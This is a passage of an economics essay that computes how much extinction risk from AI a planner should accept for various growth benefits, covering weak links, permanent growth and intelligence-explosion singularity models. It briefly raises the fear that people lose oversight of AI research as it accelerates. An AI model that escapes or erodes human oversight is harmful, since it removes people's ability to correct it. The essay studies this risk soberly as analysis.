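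GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions. Acemoglu considers AI products that manipulate people or help criminals attack computer systems. He estimates that such products could add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption, though he calls the estimate very speculative. The estimate draws on an experiment in which students were willing to pay for social media but would have paid to get everyone off it. A 0.72% loss makes λ 0.9928, and the formula then gives a negative cutoff, so the planner should refuse the technology even if it carried no risk.

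### What output and productivity data show in 2026

American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). After almost seven years of faster growth, output per hour is nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. If AI were responsible for a third of that gain, its effect would already match the most that Acemoglu expects for GDP over a decade. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused the faster growth in the first three years.

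Economists have begun to credit AI with some of the improvement. Imas wrote at first that gains in individual workplaces had not shown up in the national figures, then changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision. He notes that Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, has also changed his mind. A survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs gives this view some support, since their answers imply that AI raised productivity by 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025 alone, depending on the industry. Acemoglu expects about that much over ten years. The survey figures are executives' estimates, however, and the finance chiefs perceived much larger gains than their revenues implied.

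In Danish records, however, researchers found that two years after ChatGPT's launch there was no effect on the earnings, hours or wages of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. The study measured pay, so employers may have kept gains that it missed. American figures are compatible with that possibility. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as output per hour, and labour's share of output fell to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. If most of the gain goes to people who are already rich, it adds less to welfare than an equal rise for everyone.

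An effect as small as Acemoglu's would be almost impossible to see in these data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because it had overcounted hours worked. That correction is three times the annual effect he estimates. Weak figures would not be conclusive either, because firms that adopt a new technology often spend years reorganising and training staff, which can lower measured productivity before it rises. Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then rose in the late 1990s and fell again in the mid-2000s, as it would after a one-time rise in the level of productivity.

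Even clear evidence of a boom would not show whether it was a one-time rise in consumption or permanently faster growth. An economy on its way to a doubling over 20 years grows at 5.5% during that time, whether or not that growth will last. At γ = 2, the cutoff is 2.7% for the doubling and 3.4% for permanent 5.5% growth, so the planner loses little by not knowing which it is. Not knowing matters more under log utility, where the cutoffs are 7.5% and 20%.

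## Modelling the benefit as permanently faster growth

To raise the growth rate permanently, AI has to remove whatever holds growth to about 2% a year. In Solow's model, labour limits growth because the number of workers does not keep up with the number of machines. AI might remove this limit by replacing people in every task, so that an economy could grow just by building machines. It might also speed up research, so that technology improves faster. Jones thinks both are possible but expects them to take decades, because the tasks that still need people would hold back the rest.

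### Growth from building more machines

If machines can do every task, twice as many machines make twice as much output. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. A society that invests a share s of its output, and loses a share d of its capital to wear and tear, then grows every year at the rate

g = sA − d.

The growth rate in this formula does not fall as the economy gets richer, so growth is permanent, but it need not be fast. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) assumes that investment takes 20% of American output, that 5% of capital wears out each year and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, which makes A equal to 0.4. If a fully automated economy kept those values, it would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. With a population growing by 1%, that is 2% per person,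 the US rate since 1870. To reach 10% per person, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output or make its machines twice as productive.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect machines to improve. Their model says output needs both hardware, meaning anything that performs a physical action, and software, meaning the instructions for that action. Neither can replace the other. As long as people have to supply some of the instructions, extra robots and chips are held up by human decisions. Once programs can supply all the instructions, software grows with the number of chips, because a program can run on every available chip. Doubling the stock of chips and robots then doubles hardware, software and therefore output. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect output growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated, which is the basis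 for their figure of 20–30% a year.

That figure is extrapolated from the rapid growth of computing power during a period when chips were a small part of the economy and could draw power, materials and engineers from the rest of it. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other inputs will not run short, but they admit that chip design, cooling or the electricity grid could slow growth.

The model also links the benefit to the risk of extinction. Running companies and governing countries are tasks too, so growth would be slower if people kept those jobs. A planner therefore could not get 30% growth while people stayed in charge. The fastest growth requires AI to take over the decisions, and in the model extinction becomes possible only after AI has done so.

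### Growth from doing more research

In semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones developed in the 1990s, growth comes from new ideas. Ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so steady growth requires ever more research effort. In Jones and Tonetti's version, the stock of ideas grows a third as fast as research effort in the long run, so doubling the stock takes eight times the effort.

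A huge but one-time increase in research therefore does not raise growth permanently. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by a million overnight, after which effort grew at its old rate. The stock of ideas would grow faster for a while and end up 100 times as large as it would otherwise have been, but growth would then return to its old rate.

For growth to be permanently faster, research effort must also grow permanently faster. In his 2023 paper, Jones estimates that growth of 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it has. Human populations cannot grow that fast for long, but AI researchers run on chips, so their number could grow as fast as the supply of chips. Extra output would also pay for more chips and more research, and if that feedback is strong enough, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite.

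### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti argue that both mechanisms work slowly because tasks complement one another. Michael Kremer made the same point in his 1993 theory of economic development, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, had become brittle in the cold. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit the rest "weak links".

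A small example shows what weak links do to growth. Suppose output depends on two tasks that start out equally important, one for machines (M) and one for people (H). If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, as Acemoglu assumes for tasks in general, output is

Y = 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/H).

Let the machine task improve by 30% a year and the human task by 2%. The table gives the results, which are arithmetic.

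| Year | Machine task | Human task | Output | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 403 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1% |

This economy grows very quickly in its early years. By year 20, growth is almost back to 2%, even though the machine task is still improving by 30% a year. Output is then about twice what it would have been without AI, so AI has raised the level of output with little lasting effect on its growth rate. If machines took over the human task as well, output would grow by 30% a year permanently.

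Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the gain when machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite free software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at their preferred σ of 0.3. Cognitive work that a computer could do makes up perhaps a third of GDP, and doing all of it for free would add only 18%. In a similar example from Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Summer 2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The journal's managing editor summarises this example in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

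These gains are small partly because of the assumption that "nothing else changes". Millions of people would lose their work, and the formula assumes they find no other. If they moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be about 78% instead of 18%. At γ = 2, that would raise the cutoff from 1.2% to 3.3%. The calculation from Acemoglu's framework, in which automating a share s multiplied output by 1/(1−s)², already allowed for that move. Office workers would not all make good electricians or nurses, so the true gain is probably somewhere between 18% and 78%.

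The elasticity matters even more. At σ = 0.75, the formula gives a 238% gain for the same third of the economy, and at σ = 1 the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. That supports a value below 1, but it comes from an economy where machines could do far fewer tasks than they might soon be able to do.

### Evidence that tasks hold each other back

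Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has changed coding more than most work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The two-task formula would give that result if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release, though the fit is rough because 180% is the top of a range. They also found no matching rise in downloads, so even the 30% may overstate the benefit to users, who have no more time to try new programs than they had before.

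Longer records support the same conclusion. Conversable Economist quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. America's long-run growth rate also stayed at about 2% through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the slides for a talk in May, adds the example of radiologists. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would read the scans, but reading scans was only part of the job, and there are more radiologists today and they earn more.

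None of these technologies could do every task, though, so the record is weak evidence about one that could. It does show that a technology can improve very rapidly for fifty years without raising growth.

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has contributed to productivity growth. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in several American industries and estimate what share of each task machines did in different years. On this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In private business as a whole, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so productivity grew as work moved from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared.

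The measurement is fragile, because if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic" and mark the paper as preliminary.

### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti then run their model forward, with machines gradually taking over both production and research. The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If 5% of tasks always needed people, perfect automation of the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as rich at σ = 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at their remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually took over every task, growth would explode. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

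They simulate these endings at two speeds. When automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and for the next 75 years nobody could tell from the growth figures which ending was coming. In the intermediate case, growth approaches 19% a year, but very slowly. The 19% is uncertain because it depends on a measure of feedback that they calculate as 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, and at 1 or above growth would have no limit.

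If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a newer run of this case, included in the slides, growth reaches 13%. American output per hour has recently grown by a little over 2% a year, so the fast case has not begun.

For the rest of this century, the slow case is close to growth that starts at 2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. That growth path gives a cutoff of 0.4% at γ = 2 and 3.4% under log utility. Including the slow case's distant surge towards 19% would raise the log-utility cutoff but add almost nothing at γ = 2. If growth in the fast case rises from 4% to 10% over 20 years and then stays there, the cutoffs are 4.0% at γ = 2 and 33% under log utility.

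The choice between the two speeds therefore changes the acceptable risk about tenfold. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, which is faster than even the fast case. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links exist but expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, leaving things like energy as the weak links. Jones and Tonetti's data, the post adds, end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do. Its main evidence is that AI can complete rapidly longer tasks on a computer, a trend it claims will carry over to physical work. That claim is the weakest step in the argument, because robots, unlike programs, have to be manufactured, powered and repaired.

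*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes much of the gap between AI companies and economists to weak links. A survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) supports this, finding that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not settle how fast the economy would grow.

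### The welfare formula for constant growth

If growth is constant, welfare has an exact formula.

1. Put consumption, e^(gt), into the utility function. For γ above 1, utility in year t is ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt)/(γ−1).
2. Discount by multiplying by e^(−rt). This gives ū × e^(−rt) minus e^(−(r+(γ−1)g)t)/(γ−1).
3. Add up all future years. The sum of e^(−kt) from now to infinity is 1/k, so

W(g) = ū/r − 1/((γ−1) × (r + (γ−1)g)).

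The term ū/r is the welfare of people who enjoy the highest possible utility forever. The second term is how far welfare falls short of this maximum, and faster growth can only shrink the shortfall. At γ = 2, the maximum is 350, and the shortfall is 25 with 2% growth and 8.3 with 10% growth.

Under log utility there is no maximum. Utility in year t is ū + gt, and the discounted sum is

W(g) = ū/r + g/r²,

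or 300 + 2,500g at the standard values. Welfare is 350 at 2% growth and 550 at 10%.

Putting these into δ* = 1 − W₀/W_A gives two short formulas, with growth written as a decimal (0.10 for 10%):

δ* = (g_A − 0.02)/(14g_A + 0.24) at γ = 2,

δ* = (g_A − 0.02)/(g_A + 0.12) under log utility.

| Permanent growth with AI | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.65% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
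| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

The 10% row matches Jones's published cutoffs, except that he gets 35% instead of 36% because he uses γ = 1.01, which only approximates log utility.

Raising the assumed growth rate from Jones's 10% to Growiec and Prettner's 30% raises the acceptable extinction risk by 1.4 percentage points at γ = 2 and by 30 points under log utility. The difference is small at γ = 2 because the planner gets most of the benefit from the first few percentage points of extra growth.

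The formulas also give the size of the one-time jump in consumption that would be worth as much as permanent 10% growth. At γ = 2, consumption would have to triple at once, because dividing the shortfall of 25 by three gives 8.3. At γ = 3 it would have to rise 1.9-fold, and under log utility 55-fold. A tripling today can be as good at γ = 2, even though fifty years of 10% growth makes people 148 times as rich, because the tripling helps immediately, while most of the 148-fold gain arrives when people are already so rich that it barely matters.

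The formula can break down when γ is below 1, because welfare is finite only if r + (γ−1)g is positive. With Chetty's average estimate of γ, 0.71, this condition fails once growth exceeds 6.9%. At the 10% growth assumed with AI, welfare is infinite, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Few people would accept that conclusion, which follows from assuming that 10% growth lasts forever.

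The table assumes that consumption grows by 10% a year from today's level, but an economy that reached that growth rate by investing 40% of its output instead of 20% would first have to cut consumption by a quarter. Including that cut lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 4.1% at γ = 2 and from 36% to 35% under log utility.

The other choice is to assume 2% growth without AI. In his slides, Jones raises the possibility that technologies such as electricity and computers kept growth from slowing down rather than speeding it up, and that AI is the next technology to do so. If growth without AI would fall to 1%, an AI that only kept it at 2% would justify an extinction risk of 2.6% at γ = 2 and 7.1% under log utility. An economist who saw growth continue at 2% would wrongly conclude that AI had brought no benefit.

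### Temporary and delayed acceleration

Growth of 10% would not last forever. The next table shows how the cutoff changes if growth returns to 2% after some years. In the last row, the acceleration is permanent but starts 20 years after adoption.

| Path with AI | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth for 10 years | 9.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 10% growth for 20 years | 16% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
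| 10% growth for 40 years | 24% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth forever | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth forever, starting in year 20 | 28% | 2.3% | 0.57% |

After 20 years of 10% annual growth, people consume 7.4 times as much as today. At γ = 2, their utility is then 6.86, and its upper limit is 7, so further growth can add at most 0.14 to any year's utility. Under log utility, each additional year of fast growth raises the utility of every later year by the same amount, and fast growth has to last about 35 years to deliver half of the welfare gain from permanent fast growth.

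Under log utility, the 36% cutoff depends on what happens in the second half of this century and beyond, which nobody can forecast. At γ = 2, the constant-growth formula is off by less than half a percentage point for a planner who expects faster growth to last 20 years.

The last row matters most if Jones is right about weak links. He warns in his slides that weak links delay the benefits of AI while the harms can come quickly, and in his extinction model the whole risk falls on the day of adoption. A planner with γ = 2 who must wait 20 years for the boom should accept less than half the risk they would accept if it began immediately, for the same reasons that a slow phase-in lowers the cutoff for a level jump.

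## Modelling the benefit as growth that becomes infinite in finite time

A singularity, like the one in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, requires the growth rate to keep rising so quickly that consumption passes every finite level before a particular date. A constant growth rate, however high, cannot produce one.

### Rising growth and infinite growth

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date.

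A fully automated economy whose machines keep improving is an example of Type I. The Y = AK economy grew by 3% a year with unchanged machines. If its machines become 2% more productive every year, annual growth rises from 5% at the start to 19% in year 50 and 56% in year 100. Output is then about six billion times its starting level, but still finite.

In this example, machines improve by 2% a year no matter how good they already are. A Type II explosion requires a loop in which better technology makes technology improve faster.

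### Where the date comes from

Write A for the level of technology, and let its speed of improvement be a power of that level:

dA/dt = A^(1+ε).

The number ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the feedback. At ε = 0, technology improves in proportion to its level, which is ordinary exponential growth. When ε is positive, doubling the level of technology more than doubles its yearly improvement.

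1. Move everything containing A to one side: A^(−1−ε) dA = dt.
2. Add up both sides from the start, when A = 1, to time t: (1 − A^(−ε))/ε = t.
3. Solve for A: A(t) = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε).

The bracket reaches zero when t = 1/ε, and zero raised to a negative power is infinite. In this equation growth starts at 100% per unit of time. If it starts at a rate g instead, the date of the singularity is

T = 1/(εg).

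With growth starting at 2% a year and ε = 1, growth becomes infinite after T = 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the one after that 6.25, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before T. The path looks unremarkable for decades, with growth of 2.5% in year 10, 4% in year 25 and 10% in year 40, but growth reaches 100% in year 49. With weaker feedback of ε = 0.1, T is 500 years. With negative ε, growth slows and never becomes infinite.

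Feedback can take forms other than a power. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) gives a general test for a singularity. If technology A improves at speed f(A), a small increase dA takes time dA/f(A), so reaching infinity takes ∫ dA/f(A). A singularity occurs only if that integral is finite. It is finite for the power form with any positive ε, but infinite for f(A) = A log A. In that case technology grows as an exponential of an exponential, like output in the economy with improving machines. Growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30% therefore do not prove that a singularity is coming.

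### When automated research produces a singularity

Semi-endogenous growth theory supplies a formula for how research improves technology:

dA/dt = L^p × A^(1−q).

Here L is research labour, p is the return to adding researchers, and q is the speed at which ideas get harder to find (the papers write λ for p and β for q). If L stays constant and q is positive, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

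Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently software uses them. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes dA/dt ∝ A^p × A^(1−q) = A^(1+p−q), and the feedback is ε = p − q. A singularity occurs if p is greater than q, that is, if p/q is above 1. Ord traces this step to a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, and before them to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec.

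Researchers call p/q the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily, technology grows p/q times as fast. In Jones and Tonetti's account of the whole economy the ratio is one third, far too low for this loop to produce a singularity by itself. The ratio seems to be much higher for AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

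In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate the singularity date implied by Chan and colleagues' central values, p = 1.40 and q = 1.01. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 16.65 months. They offer this figure as an illustration, not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to the ratio p/q. With q held at 1.01, a ratio of 1.2 puts the singularity 32 months away and a ratio of 1.9 puts it seven months away. If the ratio is 1 or below, the calculation gives no date.

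The value of p also looks too high. Ord describes p as at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply yearly progress by 2.6. The fairer correction is probably to lower p and q together and keep their ratio at 1.39, because the ratio can be estimated from historical data on effort and progress more reliably than either p or q. This moves the date of the singularity to 23 months. Lowering p alone to 1, with q still at 1.01, would make the feedback slightly negative and remove the singularity.

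*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a different objection, questioning whether researchers can be counted at all. It points out that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative separates efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Running more copies of a system does not help with tasks the system cannot do.

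Chan and colleagues also consider whether the loop's other inputs could limit it. AI developers test new ideas by running experiments on chips. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Text from the internet is another possible limit, since its supply is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but biology needs slower experiments.

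### Research that takes time

The equation assumes that each gain in software feeds back into research immediately. But a company must first design, train and deploy the next system, and Chan and colleagues note that training alone can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and proves that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

In Solomonoff's 1985 example, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. If each step instead always took three months but squared the system's capability, a system that started at 2 would reach 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. Its capability would still never become infinite, because only finitely many steps fit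 before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and the gain at each step hardly matters.

Li and colleagues reach the same result by adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, which removes the singularity for every value of p/q. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central values, capability is eventually squared about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that every gain is delayed, and Li and colleagues do not extend it to systems in which some improvements take effect instantly.

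Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In the scenario he finds most plausible, today's exponential progress speeds up as AI takes over research and generation times shorten. Once they cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but constant rate, and progress later levels off as the technology nears some limit. If consumption followed such a path, the benefit would be a period of faster growth that ended with consumption at a much higher level.

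He adds that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. Physicists treat a singularity in their equations as a sign that the equations stop working before that point, and Ord suggests reading these models in the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives engineering limits on AI improvement from a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth, and shows when those limits rule out a singularity.

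Li and colleagues also examine how precisely the date of the singularity could be predicted, assuming that the equation is right and its values are known. They model improvements as arriving at random times. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the singularity has a 90% probability of arriving between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

### Evidence that the loop is strong enough

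In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now a month away, and the population is still finite. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size, because more people had more ideas and better technology fed more people. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children, and nothing in the two thousand years of data had indicated that it would.

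In a 2021 article, the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economic singularity. One route to a singularity requires capital to replace labour easily, which would raise both capital's share of income and productivity growth. He found no sign of a singularity in most of his tests, and the trends that did point towards one would take about a century to reach it if they continued. His data predate generative AI. Labour's share of American output has since fallen to a record low, which is the kind of change he was looking for, but the fall is small and could have many causes.

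The newest evidence comes from AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's measure, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in August, but Li and colleagues warn that such numbers measure activity. They do not measure how much useful research labour the agents add, so they do not give a value for ε.

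In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. Better software makes AI more capable of finding new ideas, and it also makes those ideas easier or harder to find. If, through both effects combined, a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, growth accelerates without extra people or chips. This is the condition ε > 0, applied to a period when AI does only part of the work.

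Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up imply about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this calculation, which Cunningham and colleagues call rough, the feedback is about three fifths as strong as it needs to be. Self-reports are weak evidence, as the trial with 16 experienced developers showed. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it could reach 15% soon.

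Passing the threshold would not prove that a singularity was coming, because the feedback can weaken again as chips, data or people run short. The acceleration would also be hard to detect. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting pace. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine of them to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. Nine improvements take 17.3 months on average, which leaves 1.7 months before the singularity.

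### From software to consumption

All these conditions concern software, but the cutoff depends on what people consume. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and say it is possible that only the narrow ones will accelerate. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing efficiency, AI might still do badly at work where no computer can check the result. Weak links would then limit the benefit to a one-time jump in the level of output, since free cognitive work adds only 18% to output in Jones and Tonetti's formula.

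For consumption itself to become infinite, the loop has to run through the whole economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models such a loop. Every task generates data, which makes machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation eventually becomes slow, and a long tail of tasks stays with people. If firms keep building machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, machines wear out quickly and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

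A simplified version shows why diminishing returns to data are not enough to prevent output from becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose that machines do every task and that their productivity is D^η, where D is the stock of data and η is a small positive number. Each unit of output adds data, and people invest a fixed share of output, so data and machines (K) end up growing in proportion. Output and investment are then both proportional to K^(1+η), which gives the singularity equation with ε = η. At η = 0.1, ten times as much data makes machines only 26% more productive, but output still becomes infinite in finite time. If growth starts at 3% a year and wear and tear is ignored, this takes about 330 years. A proof that growth becomes infinite in finite time can therefore be correct but irrelevant to this century.

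The model also weakens Nordhaus's tests as evidence against a singularity. Farboodi and colleagues find that growth can explode without capital first becoming a good substitute for labour across the economy, so an economist waiting for that sign might never see it.

### The cutoff for an immediate singularity

Jones assumes that infinite consumption arrives on the day of adoption, which gives AI the greatest possible benefit. The cutoff for γ above 1 follows in four steps.

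1. With infinite consumption, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is zero. Utility is ū in every year, so W_A = ū/r.
2. Without AI, welfare falls short of ū/r by 1/((γ−1) × (r + (γ−1)g₀)).
3. The cutoff 1 − W₀/W_A is that shortfall divided by ū/r.
4. The calibration sets ū = v + 1/(γ−1), so ū × (γ−1) = 1 + (γ−1)v. Substituting this gives

δ* = [1/(1 + (γ−1)v)] × [1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)].

The left-hand bracket is the share of the highest possible utility that people lack today. The right-hand bracket is the share of that gap that ordinary growth would leave unfilled over the discounted future. At γ = 2 the brackets equal 1/7 and 1/2, so the cutoff is 1/14, or 7.1%. At γ = 3 they equal 1/13 and 1/3, so the cutoff is 1/39, or 2.6%. Permanent 10% growth gave cutoffs of 4.9% and 1.9%, so infinite growth raises them only a little.

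The cutoff falls steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2. It is 57% at γ = 1.1 and 17% at γ = 1.5. Even an immediate singularity justifies a 10% risk of extinction only if γ is below about 1.77, which is within Chetty's range for γ but well below the 3 that studies of saving suggest.

Under log utility, or any γ below 1, infinite consumption brings infinite utility. W₀/W_A is then zero and the cutoff is 100%, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion "unappealing" and counts it in favour of γ above 1. The log row of his table shows 93% rather than 100% because he uses a γ of 1.01, at which utility has an upper limit of about 106, compared with 6 for a year of life today.

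The 100% acceptable risk depends on infinite welfare, all of which comes from assuming that consumption stays infinite after the singularity, where the growth equation has no solution. If consumption follows c(t) = 1/(1 − t/T), the solution for ε = 1, its logarithm averages exactly 1 over the years up to T, the same as if consumption had been a steady 2.7 times today's level. A log planner who counted only those years would see an ordinary benefit.

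With log utility, a Type I explosion can also make an extinction risk of up to 100% worth accepting, even though consumption is finite on every date. In the economy whose machines improve by 2% a year, the logarithm of output eventually grows by 2% a year too. That growth cancels the 2% discount rate, so discounted utility does not shrink in later years and its sum over all years has no limit.

### Putting a date on the singularity

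The date of the singularity matters a great deal when utility has a limit, but it makes no difference under log utility. Even a singularity a thousand years away would give a cutoff of 100% there, because an infinite benefit is still infinite after discounting.

For γ = 2 and c(t) = 1/(1 − t/T), utility is 7 − (1 − t/T) until year T and 7 from then on. The shortfall from the maximum is therefore a straight line that reaches zero in year T. Discounted and added up, it is

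1/r − (1 − e^(−rT))/(r²T).

With T = 30, this comes to 12.4, compared with 25 without AI. Welfare is then 350 − 12.4 = 337.6 with AI and 350 − 25 = 325 without it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/337.6, or 3.7%.

On this path growth starts at 1/T, so a singularity in year 10 means 10% growth from the first day. On the alternative path, consumption keeps growing by 2% a year until the singularity, then jumps to infinity. The gain in welfare at γ = 2 is then 25 × e^(−0.04T). The table gives the cutoffs for both paths.

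| Year of singularity | Growth rises steadily, γ = 2 | Growth rises steadily, γ = 3 | 2% growth until then, γ = 2 | 2% growth until then, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.1% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 0.79% |
| 30 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.43% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.54% | 1.0% | 0.13% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption that arrives without warning in ten years is worth no more than 10% growth that starts today. If it arrives in 30 years, it is worth less than an immediate doubling of consumption, for which the cutoff was 3.7%. In the row where growth rises steadily from today's 2% and consumption becomes infinite in year 50, the cutoff is 2.0%. That row probably describes a singularity better than Jones's immediate one, because output per hour is growing by little more than 2% a year.

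These figures assume that the planner takes the whole risk on the day of adoption. The danger might instead come with the explosion, as Chan and colleagues fear, because people would lose the ability to oversee AI research as it sped up. In that case, the planner could wait 30 years before choosing. Consumption would have grown to 1.8 times today's level, and at γ = 2 a risk of 3.9% would be worth accepting for an immediate singularity. That is more than the 2.3% worth accepting today for a singularity 30 years off, because the reward would follow the risk at once. It is less than the 7.1% worth accepting for an immediate singularity today, because people would be richer by then and have more to lose.

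### Replacing infinity with a finite cap

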